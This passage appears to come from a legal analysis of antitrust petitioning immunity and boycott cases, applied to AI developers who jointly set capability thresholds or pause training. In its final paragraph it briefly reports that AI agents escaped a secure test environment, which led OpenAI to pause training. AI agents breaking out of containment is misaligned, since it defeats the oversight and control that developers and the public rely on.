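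The main drawback of any such exception is that losing competitors will allege fraud, and judges can seldom assess materiality and intent without a company's internal documents. The federal government raised a related concern in 2000, when it opposed Supreme Court review of one of the Third Circuit's 1999 decisions. It warned that federal courts would end up examining how state agencies reach their decisions.

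### A forecast to Congress and a false test score

Suppose four AI developers tell a Senate committee that building larger models carries a one in ten chance of catastrophe within five years, and ask for a legislated pause. Many researchers think the figure is absurd, and the committee can invite them to testify, but nobody can check the forecast when it is made. The developers keep their immunity from antitrust liability even if the forecast proves badly wrong. They would probably keep it even if one of them had privately put the chance at one in a thousand, because Congress is the most political branch of government they could petition.

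Suppose Congress has created an agency that must halt new releases if models complete more than 30 of 100 tasks in a test of their ability to help with biological weapons. The four developers are all behind schedule and would welcome a halt. They run the test together, get a score of 12, and jointly file a report giving the score as 60. The agency halts releases for six months, and customers keep paying for older models. The reported score is a statement of fact, the developers know it is false, and the true score would not have triggered the halt.

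If the true score had been 45, the lie would not be material, because the halt would have followed anyway. If a software error had produced the 60, the developers would not have lied. The likely antitrust treatment also depends on the court.

| Statement | Third Circuit | Seventh and Ninth Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed forecast to Congress | Immune | Immune |
| Invented test score in testimony to Congress | Immune | Probably immune |
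| Invented score that causes an agency to order a halt after an adjudication | Probably immune | Probably not immune |
| Invented score that makes no difference to the agency's decision | Probably immune | Probably immune |

Customers who defeat the immunity must still prove the rest of their case, including that the halt injured them. If the immunity holds, customers may still be able to use the report as evidence under *Pennington*'s footnote 3, which Montgomery-Reeves cited with approval. For example, an email in which the developers agreed on the false score might help prove a separate private pause.

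### Liability outside antitrust law

In its Supreme Court brief, Merck listed federal crimes that already cover deception of government, including false statements, obstruction, falsifying documents and perjury. The false-statements law applies fully to federal agencies, but in Congress it covers only certain matters, such as committee investigations, so it may not cover an unsworn lie in ordinary lobbying. Such a lie isn't perjury either, because perjury requires an oath. A lawyer who knowingly submits false evidence can also lose the right to practise.

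A developer that sells to government faces another risk under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment. Two former Merck employees brought such a case over the mumps vaccine in 2010. They lost because the government kept buying the vaccine after learning of their allegations, which suggested that the alleged falsehoods were not material to its decision to buy.

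State consumer law may help buyers, but they have to show that the lie affected their purchase. The doctors lost their New York and New Jersey consumer claims because they had not relied on the disputed statements when they bought the vaccine. Customers of an AI developer would face the same difficulty if they had never seen the report it filed with an agency.

Competitors can sue for defamation if the lie is about them. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a man who had been seeking appointment as a federal prosecutor sued over letters to President Reagan that he said libelled him. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition does not absolutely protect damaging falsehoods. A developer that knowingly tells a senator that a competitor hid a dangerous test result could therefore face a libel suit, even if it is lobbying for a law it sincerely wants.

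## Lobbying a private standards body: Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988)

Firms often try to shape a law before any official sees it by influencing the private body that drafts it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a steel company argued that petitioning immunity covers this too. The body was the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many state and local governments enact each edition with little or no change. The company lost, and the decision is a serious obstacle for competitors who want to set a limit through an industry body and defend it as lobbying.

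### 230 new members

Electrical wires run through the walls of buildings in hollow tubes called conduit. In 1980, when almost all conduit was steel, Indian Head began to sell plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit. Scientists had some reason to fear that the plastic might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes. Indian Head asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 edition of the Code, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

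Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and its own sales agents, and they agreed to pack the association's meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people. Allied alone found 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships, registration and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and few had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion.

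The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 edition, and for all buildings in 1987.

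Indian Head sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act in October 1981. Allied admitted that it had conspired to keep plastic out of the Code and had a financial interest in doing so. The jury, which applied the rule of reason, found that Allied had followed the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, or $11.4 million after trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought the association was "akin to a legislature". The Second Circuit reinstated the verdict, and the Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two.

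### Which lost sales Allied had to pay for

The vote against plastic conduit could lose Indian Head sales in two ways. A city might enact the 1981 Code, making it illegal for builders there to use the product. Builders might also avoid plastic conduit in cities that allowed it, because private testing laboratories normally would not list a product that failed to meet the Code, many insurers would not cover a building that contained one, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not handle one.

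The jury's award covered only sales Indian Head lost through these private reactions, not sales it lost because a government had enacted the Code. The Second Circuit described the injury as the "stigma" of being left out of the Code, which Allied had made worse by advertising the exclusion. The following invented figures show how the rule divides a year's losses.

| Why customers did not buy plastic conduit | Lost profit | Recoverable? |
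|---|---|---|
| Their city had enacted the 1981 Code | $700,000 | No |
| Their city allowed it, but their insurers followed the Code | $200,000 | Yes |
| Their city allowed it, but local distributors stocked only products the Code approved | $100,000 | Yes |

In this example, Indian Head could recover $300,000, or $900,000 after trebling. It could not recover the other $700,000, because that loss resulted from elected officials' choice to enact the Code, even though the same rigged vote led to both kinds of loss. *Pennington* had divided the coal company's losses similarly.

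The two injuries were less clearly separated at trial. The judge thought Indian Head had relied entirely on the harm from legislation, and Allied complained in its brief that the stigma theory first appeared at a hearing after the verdict (quoted in Stephen Calkins, *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, 1988). The Supreme Court simply accepted the Second Circuit's account of what the jury had compensated. *Allied Tube* is therefore strong authority for separating the two injuries but offers little help in measuring them.

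The source of the injury also decided a case against Joor, a manufacturer of metal tanks. Joor was losing sales to companies that repaired old underground tanks by lining them, and it persuaded the Western Fire Chiefs Association to discourage lining in its model fire code. Sessions Tank Liners sued. In 1987 the Ninth Circuit held that Joor was immune, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Allied Tube*. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit again ruled for Joor, this time because Sessions complained only of injuries that came directly from government action. Unlike the association in *Allied Tube*, the fire chiefs' association let only public officials vote, so Joor could not have packed its meeting with employees.

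### Brennan's reasoning

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion held that immunity depends on the "source, context, and nature" of the restraint. If the restraint results from valid government action, the people who asked for it are immune. If it results directly from private action, the private parties are immune only if the harm is incidental to a valid effort to influence government. In *Noerr*, the railroads' publicity cost truckers some customers, but that harm was incidental to the railroads' effort to influence government.

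Allied argued first that the association was effectively a legislature because governments routinely adopted its standards. Brennan answered that no government had given the association official authority, and that some of its decision-makers stood to gain by restricting competition. Courts presume that a government acts in the public interest unless someone shows otherwise, but they don't presume this of private companies such as steel producers.

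Allied also argued that, even if the association was private, the harm was incidental to a genuine attempt to influence legislation. It wrote in its brief that "the road to Albany, Phoenix and Sacramento begins at" the association, because governments lacked the expertise to second-guess the Code. Brennan conceded that the campaign was not a sham, that the Code's own effect on the market was mostly incidental to Allied's effort to influence government, and that *Noerr* had protected indirect petitioning.

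Brennan still refused to protect everything competitors do together that is sincerely meant to influence government. If the law did that, competitors could fix a price as long as they also proposed it to a regulator. They could also jointly cut output and say they wanted to "dramatize the plight of their industry and spur legislative action". That last example could easily describe AI developers who stop work together to persuade Congress that their technology is dangerous.

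In Brennan's view, Allied differed from the railroads because its recruits cast the deciding votes themselves, while the railroads had to persuade a governor who could have turned them down. The votes also had commercial force, because an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, sell or buy certain products, and the association's members included firms that made, sold and bought such products. Brennan called Allied's conduct commercial activity with a political impact.

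The Court limited the holding to cases in which a party with an economic interest "exercises decisionmaking authority in formulating a product standard" for a private association of market participants. Such a party has no immunity for the standard's own effect on the market. Allied could still present accurate scientific evidence against plastic conduit to the association and lobby every state and local government with full immunity.

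Brennan admitted that the case was close to the line. Calkins counted five uses of the phrase "context and nature" in the opinion and thought they gave little clear guidance. The phrase is vague, but the facts Brennan relied on are easier to work with. A court can ask whether the defendants made the decision or only argued for it, and whether private firms or a government then kept the product off the market.

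### White's fear for useful codes

Justice White, who had written *Pennington*, dissented, joined by Justice O'Connor. He pointed out that if legislatures wrote electrical codes themselves, Allied and its supporters could testify together against plastic conduit without antitrust risk, whatever their motives. He saw no reason for them to lose that protection just because legislatures had left the drafting to a private body whose text the legislatures were almost certain to adopt. According to his dissent, reproduced on FindLaw, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted this Code word for word, and another 19 states had adopted it with only minor changes.

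More than 400 private organisations were writing codes and standards at the time, and White feared that the decision would make their work harder. A safety code has to exclude some products, and the manufacturers of competing products often know most about the dangers. Allied would have harmed Indian Head just as much if it had recruited nobody and won the vote with an honest argument about toxic fumes. White expected manufacturers in that position to keep quiet to avoid a suit for treble damages in which a jury decided whether the product was safe.

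Brennan replied that the holding did not cover mere efforts to persuade a standards body, and that many such bodies consist of experts with no economic interest in the outcome. White thought nearly all of them let interested companies vote, because governments trust these bodies for the knowledge those companies bring. He would have relied on the sham exception for serious abuse. But Allied sincerely wanted governments to adopt a code without plastic conduit, and Brennan refused to extend "sham" to disreputable methods in a footnote to his opinion.

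White's concern about honest participants is harder to dismiss. They have another protection, since losing immunity does not make a standard unlawful. Calkins describes two 1988 appeals, one involving the American Petroleum Institute and the other the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute, in which trade associations won without a trial because their standards had not restrained competition. Neither court needed petitioning immunity to rule for them. But a defendant may have to hand over years of correspondence before it gets such a ruling, and a volunteer engineer on a committee may well decide that the work isn't worth the trouble.

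### What fair procedure changes

Courts usually judge private standards under the rule of reason because standards can help competition as well as harm it. *Standards-Development Organizations*, a legal reference work, cites a 2008 Fifth Circuit decision on compatibility standards. The court said these standards can let manufacturers of related products work on a larger scale and can reduce the time customers spend searching. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky adds that industry rules are often quicker and more flexible than government regulation, but warns that competitors can use them against new rivals.

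A safety standard can give customers information they cannot easily get themselves. A builder, for example, cannot fire-test every brand of conduit before choosing one. This benefit counts under the rule of reason because it helps customers compare products, whereas the ban in *Professional Engineers* kept clients from comparing engineers.

Fair procedure makes the claimed benefit more believable. A judge or jury may struggle to decide whether plastic conduit is dangerous, but can see who voted on it and what evidence they had. Brennan wrote that private safety standards can benefit competition when they are based on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result. An association's own rules may not ensure this, since Allied had obeyed them. Even Allied's lawyer conceded that immunity would not apply if the rules had given steel companies a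 veto over changes to the Code.

Congress later gave standards organisations some of the protection that White wanted. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards development. It also limits an organisation's liability to ordinary rather than treble damages if the organisation has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its work. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Act does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation, so a company that rigs a vote can still owe treble damages.

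Courts have said little about what counts as a balance of interests. The question arose in *NSS Labs v. Symantec*. NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity software, accused Symantec and other software companies of using a standards organisation to agree on a boycott of testers that did not follow the organisation's testing standard. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in June 2019. Baron and Larouche (2019) argue that the department interpreted the balance requirement too narrowly, and note that there are few precedents. AI developers would face a similar question if they wrote standards for the independent laboratories that test their models. An organisation in which developers hold nine votes and testers hold one would be easy to attack, but it is uncertain what split would be balanced enough.

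### AI thresholds as drafts and as binding rules

AI developers already have organisations in which they could agree on safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it has published reports on how developers test models for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds for responding to them. Also in 2023, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. None of these documents limits how capable a model may be. An industry body that set such a limit would take a much greater antitrust risk.

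Suppose a forum of five leading developers votes that no company should sell a model that completes more than 30 of 100 tasks in a test of how well it helps with biological weapons. If the forum sends this text to Congress as a draft bill, and each developer continues to decide for itself what to sell, petitioning immunity covers both the request and any harm the resulting statute does to competition, even if the developers wrote the entire statute.

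If the forum's rules instead bind its members from the day of the vote, the developers have privately agreed to pause every model above the threshold. Customers who have to wait for better models can challenge that agreement immediately. Sending the same text to Congress would not make the agreement immune, since Allied also wanted legislation and still had to pay for the harm its private standard caused. The same distinction will matter for the alleged AI working group in the September 2026 lawsuit.

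A threshold that the forum only recommends is harder to classify. Insurers and business customers might treat it as a requirement, as they did with the electrical code. A start-up whose model completes 35 of the tasks could then lose sales although no law forbids the model and no developer has promised to hold anything back. Its case would depend heavily on how the forum chose the number. Suppose independent scientists recommended a limit of 50, but the developers outvoted them and set it at 30 because their own models scored 28 and the start-up's scored 35. That would be close to what Allied did. If the scientists had chosen 30 on published evidence, and the developers had only given them accurate information, *Allied Tube* would not take away the developers' immunity. The forum could also make a good defence under the rule of reason.

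Calling the threshold a draft for legislators would help only if the forum treated it as one. A published draft bill may scare some customers away from the start-up, but that harm resembles the incidental harm from the railroads' publicity. If the forum also sold safety certificates based on the draft, it would be using the draft in the market, and a court would probably treat it as a private standard.

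Later legislation would limit the start-up's damages but not eliminate them. Suppose the forum publishes its recommendation on 1 January, the start-up loses $2 million in profit a month, and a federal statute imposing the same threshold takes effect on 1 July. If the start-up proves that the developers violated the Sherman Act, it can claim $12 million for the first six months, or $36 million after trebling. It cannot claim for sales that the statute prevents from July onwards.

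The developers would face more legal risk if they jointly enforced the threshold against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer sue, and in *Allied Tube* Brennan cited the case to show that courts scrutinize joint enforcement of a standard more strictly than mere agreement on one. Cloud companies in the AI forum would run the same risk if they agreed not to rent computing power to any developer whose models exceeded the threshold.

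A forum that wants to recommend thresholds without writing a bill could reduce its risk by adopting safeguards the fire association lacked. It could cap the votes of any one company or group of allied companies, give independent scientists and smaller developers real power over the result, publish its evidence, and hear appeals from anyone whose model it excludes. Each developer should then decide separately whether to follow the recommendation. These steps would greatly strengthen a rule of reason defence, but they would not protect an agreement whose real purpose was to spare the developers from competing.

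Congress could also make it harder to tell a private standard from a public one by enacting the forum's threshold "as amended from time to time". If the forum later lowered the limit from 30 tasks to 20 and no official reviewed the change, the developers would have trouble arguing that Congress had chosen the new number. They would have a stronger case if the statute fixed the limit at 30, or if a federal agency had to examine and approve each change before it took effect.

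## Stopping work until government acts: FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990)

In *Allied Tube*, Justice Brennan warned that competitors could not cut output to spur legislators into action and then claim immunity. Less than two years later, the Supreme Court decided a case very close to his example, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). Defence lawyers in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was illegal, although it was willing to assume that the lawyers deserved the money.

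### Fifteen days without new cases

The Constitution requires government to provide a lawyer for criminal defendants who cannot afford one. In Washington, salaried public defenders generally handled the most serious felonies. For the other 85 percent of cases, the city appointed private lawyers and paid them by the hour. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, but about 100 regulars received most of the appointments and earned almost all their income from them. One lawyer estimated that their income averaged about $20,000 a year, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*.

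The city paid $30 an hour for time in court and $20 for other work. Those rates dated from 1970, and consumer prices had since risen by 147 percent. In large cities in 1983, private lawyers with less than two years' experience typically charged $64 an hour. Bar organisations had complained about the fees since 1975. A bill to raise them to $50 died in committee in 1982, and a bill for $35 failed to pass the next year, although nobody had testified against it. A law school dean advised the lawyers to do "something dramatic". In early August 1983 the mayor, Marion Barry, told them he sympathised but had no money for an increase.

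The lawyers formed a strike committee, which aimed for $55 an hour in court and $45 out of court.

| Date in 1983 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | About 100 lawyers resolved to refuse new cases after 6 September unless legislation had raised their fees |
| 6 September | About 90 percent of the regulars stopped taking new cases |
| 15 September | Leading figures in the city's criminal justice system warned the mayor of a crisis within days, and the mayor made an offer |
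| 19 September | The lawyers voted to accept it |
| 20 September | The city council unanimously raised the fees to $35 an hour |
| 21 September | The regulars began taking new cases again |

The mayor had also promised to support a later permanent increase to the hourly rates the committee wanted, $55 in court and $45 outside it. For a case that took 4 hours in court and 10 outside it, a lawyer would have earned $320 at the old rates. The new law raised this to $490, and the permanent rates would raise it to $670.

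The boycott worked because the city could not replace the boycotting lawyers. New defendants kept arriving, the public defenders had too many cases within days, and lawyers from the large firms gave little help. An administrative judge later attributed this partly to their "universal distaste for criminal law". The boycotters had also made help harder to find. According to a Justice Department filing in the Supreme Court, law firms that had been willing to work for free were asked not to take cases during a boycott.

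### From the commission to the Supreme Court

The FTC charged the lawyers' association and four of its officers with unfair competition, under a statute that also covers violations of the Sherman Act. After a three-week hearing, the FTC's administrative judge found the charges true and rejected the lawyers' defences. He still recommended dismissing the case, concluding that "there was no harm done" because city officials themselves thought better-paid lawyers would do better work.

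The commissioners disagreed and held that the boycott was illegal under the per se rule. They also held that it would cost the city another $4 million to $5 million a year, roughly doubling the $4.6 million or so it had paid the lawyers in 1982. They ordered the association not to organise another boycott, but left the lawyers free to lobby and publicise their complaints.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the order aside in 1988. It agreed that the lawyers had restrained trade and that *Noerr* did not protect them. But it thought the First Amendment gave some protection to a boycott meant partly to send the public a political message. It relied on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card in protest, which held that government may restrict conduct that carries a message only as far as it needs to for an important purpose unrelated to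 the message. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the FTC first had to prove that the lawyers had market power, the ability to raise prices profitably.

The Supreme Court reversed in January 1990. All nine justices agreed that petitioning immunity did not cover the boycott, but they split six to three over whether the FTC had to prove market power.

### A restraint as the means of getting a law

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, explained that the restraint on truckers in *Noerr* was the intended result of the laws the railroads sought. The Washington lawyers restrained trade themselves to get a law passed, and the council's vote ended that restraint rather than creating one.

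A court can apply this distinction by asking what would have happened if government had done nothing. Truckers would have faced no new limits if every legislature had ignored the railroads. The lawyers' boycott, however, would still have left the city short of defence lawyers while it lasted. Stevens stressed that the boycott would have harmed competition just as much during those two weeks even if no legislation had followed.

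The agreements also differed. As the Justice Department argued in its Supreme Court brief, the railroads had agreed only to try to influence opinion, whereas the lawyers had agreed to withhold their services from a buyer until it paid more. When firms have agreed only to ask for a law, nobody loses anything if the government refuses. The city, however, could refuse the lawyers only by accepting a breakdown in its courts.

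Because the FTC wanted only a ban on future boycotts, Stevens did not have to decide whether the city could have sued to recover the higher fees. The FTC estimated the cost of those fees at $4 million to $5 million a year, but elected officials had enacted them, and in *Pennington* the Supreme Court had refused damages for the effects of a valid government order. The city's position was unusual because it had passed the law and was also the customer the boycott had pressured.

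### Why a good cause did not help

Stevens assumed in the lawyers' favour that the old fees may have been unreasonably low, that the new ones may have given poor defendants better lawyers, and that the city might not have raised fees for years without a boycott. These assumptions did not change the outcome, because the lawyers were in effect arguing that they had fixed a reasonable price, a defence courts had rejected since the 1890s. *Professional Engineers* had also barred the argument that less competition would improve the quality of the work.

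The lawyers didn't compete on price, since the city paid everyone the same rate, but before the boycott each had decided independently whether to work at that rate and how often. If too few had come forward, the city would have had to offer more. The FTC found that the old rate had attracted enough lawyers, although this is little evidence of how well an overworked lawyer on $20 an hour could prepare a case.

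The lawyers had a better argument than the Court allowed. As the only buyer of their work, the city could hold down their fees, much as a monopolist can raise prices, and its voters had little reason to care how well it treated people accused of crimes. Employees facing a single buyer can often strike lawfully under the labour exemption discussed in *Pennington*, but that exemption did not cover the lawyers because they were independent businesspeople. This is a good reason for Congress to exempt them, but it does not make their boycott a petition.

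Public support did not help the lawyers either. They picketed and distributed press kits, and the *Washington Post* endorsed the boycott in an editorial. Stevens reasoned that every boycott involves expression, since its organisers must at least tell the target what they want. Publicity may win sympathy for the demand, but customers still cannot get the service. He feared that an exception for boycotts with an expressive purpose would leave "a gaping hole" in antitrust law, because competitors could qualify for it just by seeking publicity.

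### The civil-rights boycott in Mississippi

The lawyers' best precedent was a 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court had protected a boycott. In March 1966 black citizens of Port Gibson, Mississippi, presented local officials with demands including desegregated schools, black policemen and an end to verbal abuse by the police. They received no satisfactory answer, and on 1 April several hundred people at a meeting of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, voted unanimously to boycott the area's white merchants.

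The merchants sued in 1969. A state judge held the NAACP and more than 100 other defendants liable for about $1.25 million, partly under Mississippi's antitrust statute. The state's supreme court rejected the antitrust ground but upheld liability for most of the defendants, because some boycotters had used threats and violence. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott and that the merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct, such as violence.

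Stevens had written that opinion too, and in 1990 he explained why it did not help the lawyers. The people of Port Gibson had wanted equal treatment and "sought no special advantage for themselves". The lawyers' immediate aim was to raise their own pay, however much they also cared about their clients. They replied that they too were defending a constitutional right, the right of poor defendants to a lawyer. Stevens did not think this was enough, because if sincere constitutional concern excused a boycott, almost any government contractor could refuse to work until the government accepted the contractor's view of its duties.

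Stevens drew the contrast between equality and money a little too sharply. One of the demands in Port Gibson was that stores hire black clerks and cashiers, and the state judge had found that the boycott moved trade to black merchants. A more useful distinction is who withheld what. The Mississippi boycotters were mainly customers who stopped buying, and did not compete with the merchants. The lawyers were competing sellers who stopped selling so that the buyer would pay them all more. In *Claiborne Hardware* itself, the Court said that government may stop businesses from associating to suppress competition.

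### Persuasion or pressure?

Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, agreed that the boycott was not automatically immune but objected to the per se rule, which lets the government presume harm. He thought the First Amendment did not allow that presumption for a boycott that also expressed a political view. He would have required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had enough market power to coerce the city.

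Brennan also doubted that the lawyers had forced the raise. Nearly everyone who mattered already agreed that the fees were too low, but officials feared that voters would resent a raise for people who defended accused criminals. Brennan thought the boycott drew public attention to the fees and made it politically safe for officials to do what they already wanted. He compared the lawyers' sacrifice of income to a hunger strike, which can express commitment in a way that a letter to the editor cannot. He added that boycotts have been an important means of expression for groups with little money, from the American colonists to the civil-rights movement.

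Justice Blackmun agreed with Brennan's reasoning but would have ended the case immediately. Because lawyers are officers of the court, the city could have ordered them to represent poor defendants without pay. Blackmun therefore thought the boycott had no real economic force and that the city's decision to pay was political.

Stevens compared the per se rule to a speed limit. A skilled driver may speed without hurting anyone, but the police don't have to prove danger each time, and painting a political slogan on the car doesn't exempt the driver. Even competitors without much market power can do harm until customers find replacements.

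The majority's account of what happened in Washington is more convincing. In early August the mayor had no money for a raise. He found some on 15 September, nine days into the boycott and the same day he received the warning about the courts. That looks much more like pressure than persuasion. Blackmun was right that the city could have ordered the lawyers to work, but it would have had to enforce that order against nearly everyone who knew how to do the job.

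Brennan's general point is harder to answer. A boycott by a few small sellers whom customers can easily replace may be almost entirely a political gesture, yet it would still be illegal under the majority's speed-limit argument. In a footnote, however, Stevens emphasised that the lawyers had fixed a price as well as joining a boycott. He left open the possibility that a court could apply the rule of reason when competitors jointly refuse to deal for a purpose other than raising prices.

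Brennan would not have protected every boycott with a message. He wrote that a cartel in a regulated industry could not escape the per se rule by raising prices to communicate with government, "any more than a terrorist" could claim immunity for violence that expressed a political view.

### California's home insurers

California homeowners have since accused insurance companies of a similar boycott. In January 2025, wildfires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles. That April, 60 households that had lost their homes sued 49 companies in 16 insurance groups, including State Farm. Their suit, one of two related cases, alleges that from about 2022 the insurers agreed to stop issuing or renewing fire insurance in certain areas.

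According to the complaint, the insurers also agreed not to compete for customers whom another insurer had dropped. Those homeowners had to turn to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, which is made up of the state's property insurers. The plan covers only a few risks, such as fire, pays at most $3 million per policy and generally charges more per dollar of coverage. The homeowners say the companies reduced their potential losses this way while continuing to sell the same people other kinds of insurance.

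The insurers denied that the complaint described an antitrust violation and claimed petitioning immunity as one defence. They argued that the alleged conspiracy had "one overarching goal", to press California's insurance commissioner to allow higher rates.

On 1 May 2026 the Justice Department rejected this defence in its *United States' Statement of Interest*, calling the Washington lawyers' case "directly on point". The alleged boycott was the means of getting higher rates, and it would have left homeowners with worse insurance even if the commissioner had never changed a rule. The department said this was exactly the kind of conduct Brennan had warned about in *Allied Tube*. The homeowners sued under California law, but the state's courts apply petitioning immunity as federal courts do.

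The department also relied on the First Circuit's *Sandy River Nursing Care v. Aetna Casualty* (1993), which partly answers the question about damages that the lawyers' case left open. The plaintiffs accused insurers of boycotting to make a state allow higher rates. They sued over the higher rates that regulators later approved, and lost under a separate antitrust exemption. But the court said they would have had a viable claim for harm during the boycott itself, such as reduced availability of insurance.

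Suppose a boycott leaves a family with $3 million of coverage from the FAIR Plan on a house that costs $4 million to rebuild. If the house burns down, the family can claim the missing $1 million as harm from the boycott. If the commissioner later lets every insurer charge $500 more a year, the family would find it much harder to recover the extra $500, because a public official approved it.

Judge Samantha Jessner of the Los Angeles Superior Court let the antitrust claims proceed on 14 May. Belcher (2026), in *Judge lets wildfire insurance collusion claims proceed*, reports that she rejected the petitioning defence because the alleged wrong was the joint refusal to insure people. She also thought the homeowners had alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement rather than just similar decisions. She excused several smaller insurers unless the homeowners could link them more clearly to the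 conspiracy. The ruling also covered a proposed class action by people who had paid the FAIR Plan's higher premiums, according to the Miami Herald's *SoCal judge denies move to dismiss State Farm collusion lawsuit*.

The ruling assumed that the homeowners' allegations were true. State Farm pointed out that the judge had not addressed their accuracy, and the Justice Department took no position on it. The insurers have an obvious innocent explanation, since a company that cannot charge enough to cover wildfire risk has good reason to leave on its own. If each insurer made that decision independently, it broke no antitrust law, even if it also told the commissioner it would return when rates rose.

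### AI developers who stop training together

Suppose four leading AI developers announce that they have agreed to stop training new models until Congress passes a pause. Petitioning immunity covers their announcement and their joint request to Congress, because both are petitions, but it does not cover the agreement to stop. That agreement would make customers wait for better models from the first day, whether or not Congress acted.

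Small changes in the plan can change the legal position considerably.

| Plan | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The four keep training and jointly ask for a legislated pause | Immune |
| The four agree to stop training until Congress acts | No immunity for the agreement to stop |
| The four agree to sell nothing to federal agencies until Congress acts | No immunity, and very close to the lawyers' boycott |
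| Each of the four decides independently to stop | No agreement, so no need for immunity |
| Subscribers agree to cancel until Congress acts | Probably protected by the First Amendment, as in *Claiborne Hardware* |

The developers could object that the lawyers wanted more money, while the developers are not asking for a higher price. That difference matters more to how a court would judge the agreement than to whether petitioning immunity covers it. *Allied Tube* mentioned output restrictions separately from price agreements, and Stevens quoted that passage in full. He also adopted the D.C. Circuit's explanation that competitors can fix a price either by naming it or by agreeing on a level of output that will raise it. A court that saw the halt as a simple output restriction could therefore still apply the per se rule.

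The developers' best hope would be the footnote about price fixing and judges' reluctance to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar kind of agreement. If they persuaded the court to use the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would have to show that the halt harmed competition. This might be hard if other companies kept releasing models that customers liked as much, but it would be easier if the four made the best models and customers had no comparable alternative. *Professional Engineers* would still rule out a defence based on safety.

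They might then cite *Claiborne Hardware* and argue that they were trying to save lives, not make money. The defence would be stronger if the halt plainly cost them money, although the lawyers gave up income during their boycott and the majority did not count this in their favour. AI developers might save billions of dollars by not training, and could keep selling their current models without worrying that one of the other three would overtake them. In *Allied Tube*, the Court refused this defence to a company that acted only partly for commercial reasons and stood to gain from less competition. A court would probably refuse it here too.

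*Mixed-Motive Boycotts*, an *Arizona Law Review* article, distinguishes economic boycotts, which aim to increase the participants' market power, from political ones, which have a noncommercial purpose. A sincere AI halt could fit both descriptions. Like the trial lawyers, who may have cared mainly about their clients, the developers may care mainly about safety and still weaken competition in their own market.

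The developers' second argument would be that they are asking Congress to bind them too. This does not address their legal problem, which is what they do while they wait for Congress, rather than what they ask for. Their request may seem more public-spirited than the railroads', which sought limits on somebody else, or the lawyers', which sought a benefit. But the railroads' request was immune although it was selfish, and the lawyers' sincere desire for the law did not make their boycott immune.

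Members of a cartel also want everyone to be bound, since none of them gains by cutting output alone. A court could easily see the developers' wish for equal limits as a reason to make a private agreement, rather than as proof that they had no commercial motive.

A joint halt would also differ from the lawyers' boycott in how government could respond. The city could end the boycott by giving the lawyers what they wanted, but if Congress passed the pause the AI developers wanted, the law would continue the halt. Threatening not to train until Congress forbids training is therefore a strange way to put pressure on anyone. The developers could argue that this makes their halt closer to the hunger strike in Brennan's opinion, because it mainly shows that they are sincere. But plaintiffs could argue that it shows the developers wanted the halt for its own sake and that the appeal to Congress was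 an excuse.

Neither argument would restore the immunity. Even if Congress passed a pause, customers could still sue over the time they had waited before it took effect.

A very short halt would carry less practical risk. If the developers all stopped training for an hour on the day of a Senate hearing, hardly any customer could show a loss, and a private plaintiff who cannot show an injury gets no damages. The agreement would still have no petitioning immunity, and Stevens's remarks about speed limits suggest that a government lawyer might not have to prove harm if the per se rule applied. But even in the lawyers' case, where the boycott did much more damage, one FTC commissioner thought suing was a poor use of the agency's money.

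### Stopping alone

A single developer can stop training and tell Congress that it will not resume until there is a law. Section 1 requires an agreement, and this developer has none. It may have the same motives as the four in the joint halt, and its customers may wait just as long for its next model. But those customers can switch to its competitors, which have a strong incentive to win them over.

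Developers sometimes stop on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for a second time after its AI agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline that appeared with Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Even the subscribers suing the four companies accept that each may slow down for safety, and they do not object to the companies asking government for regulation. They object to the companies agreeing with each other to slow down, as *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports.

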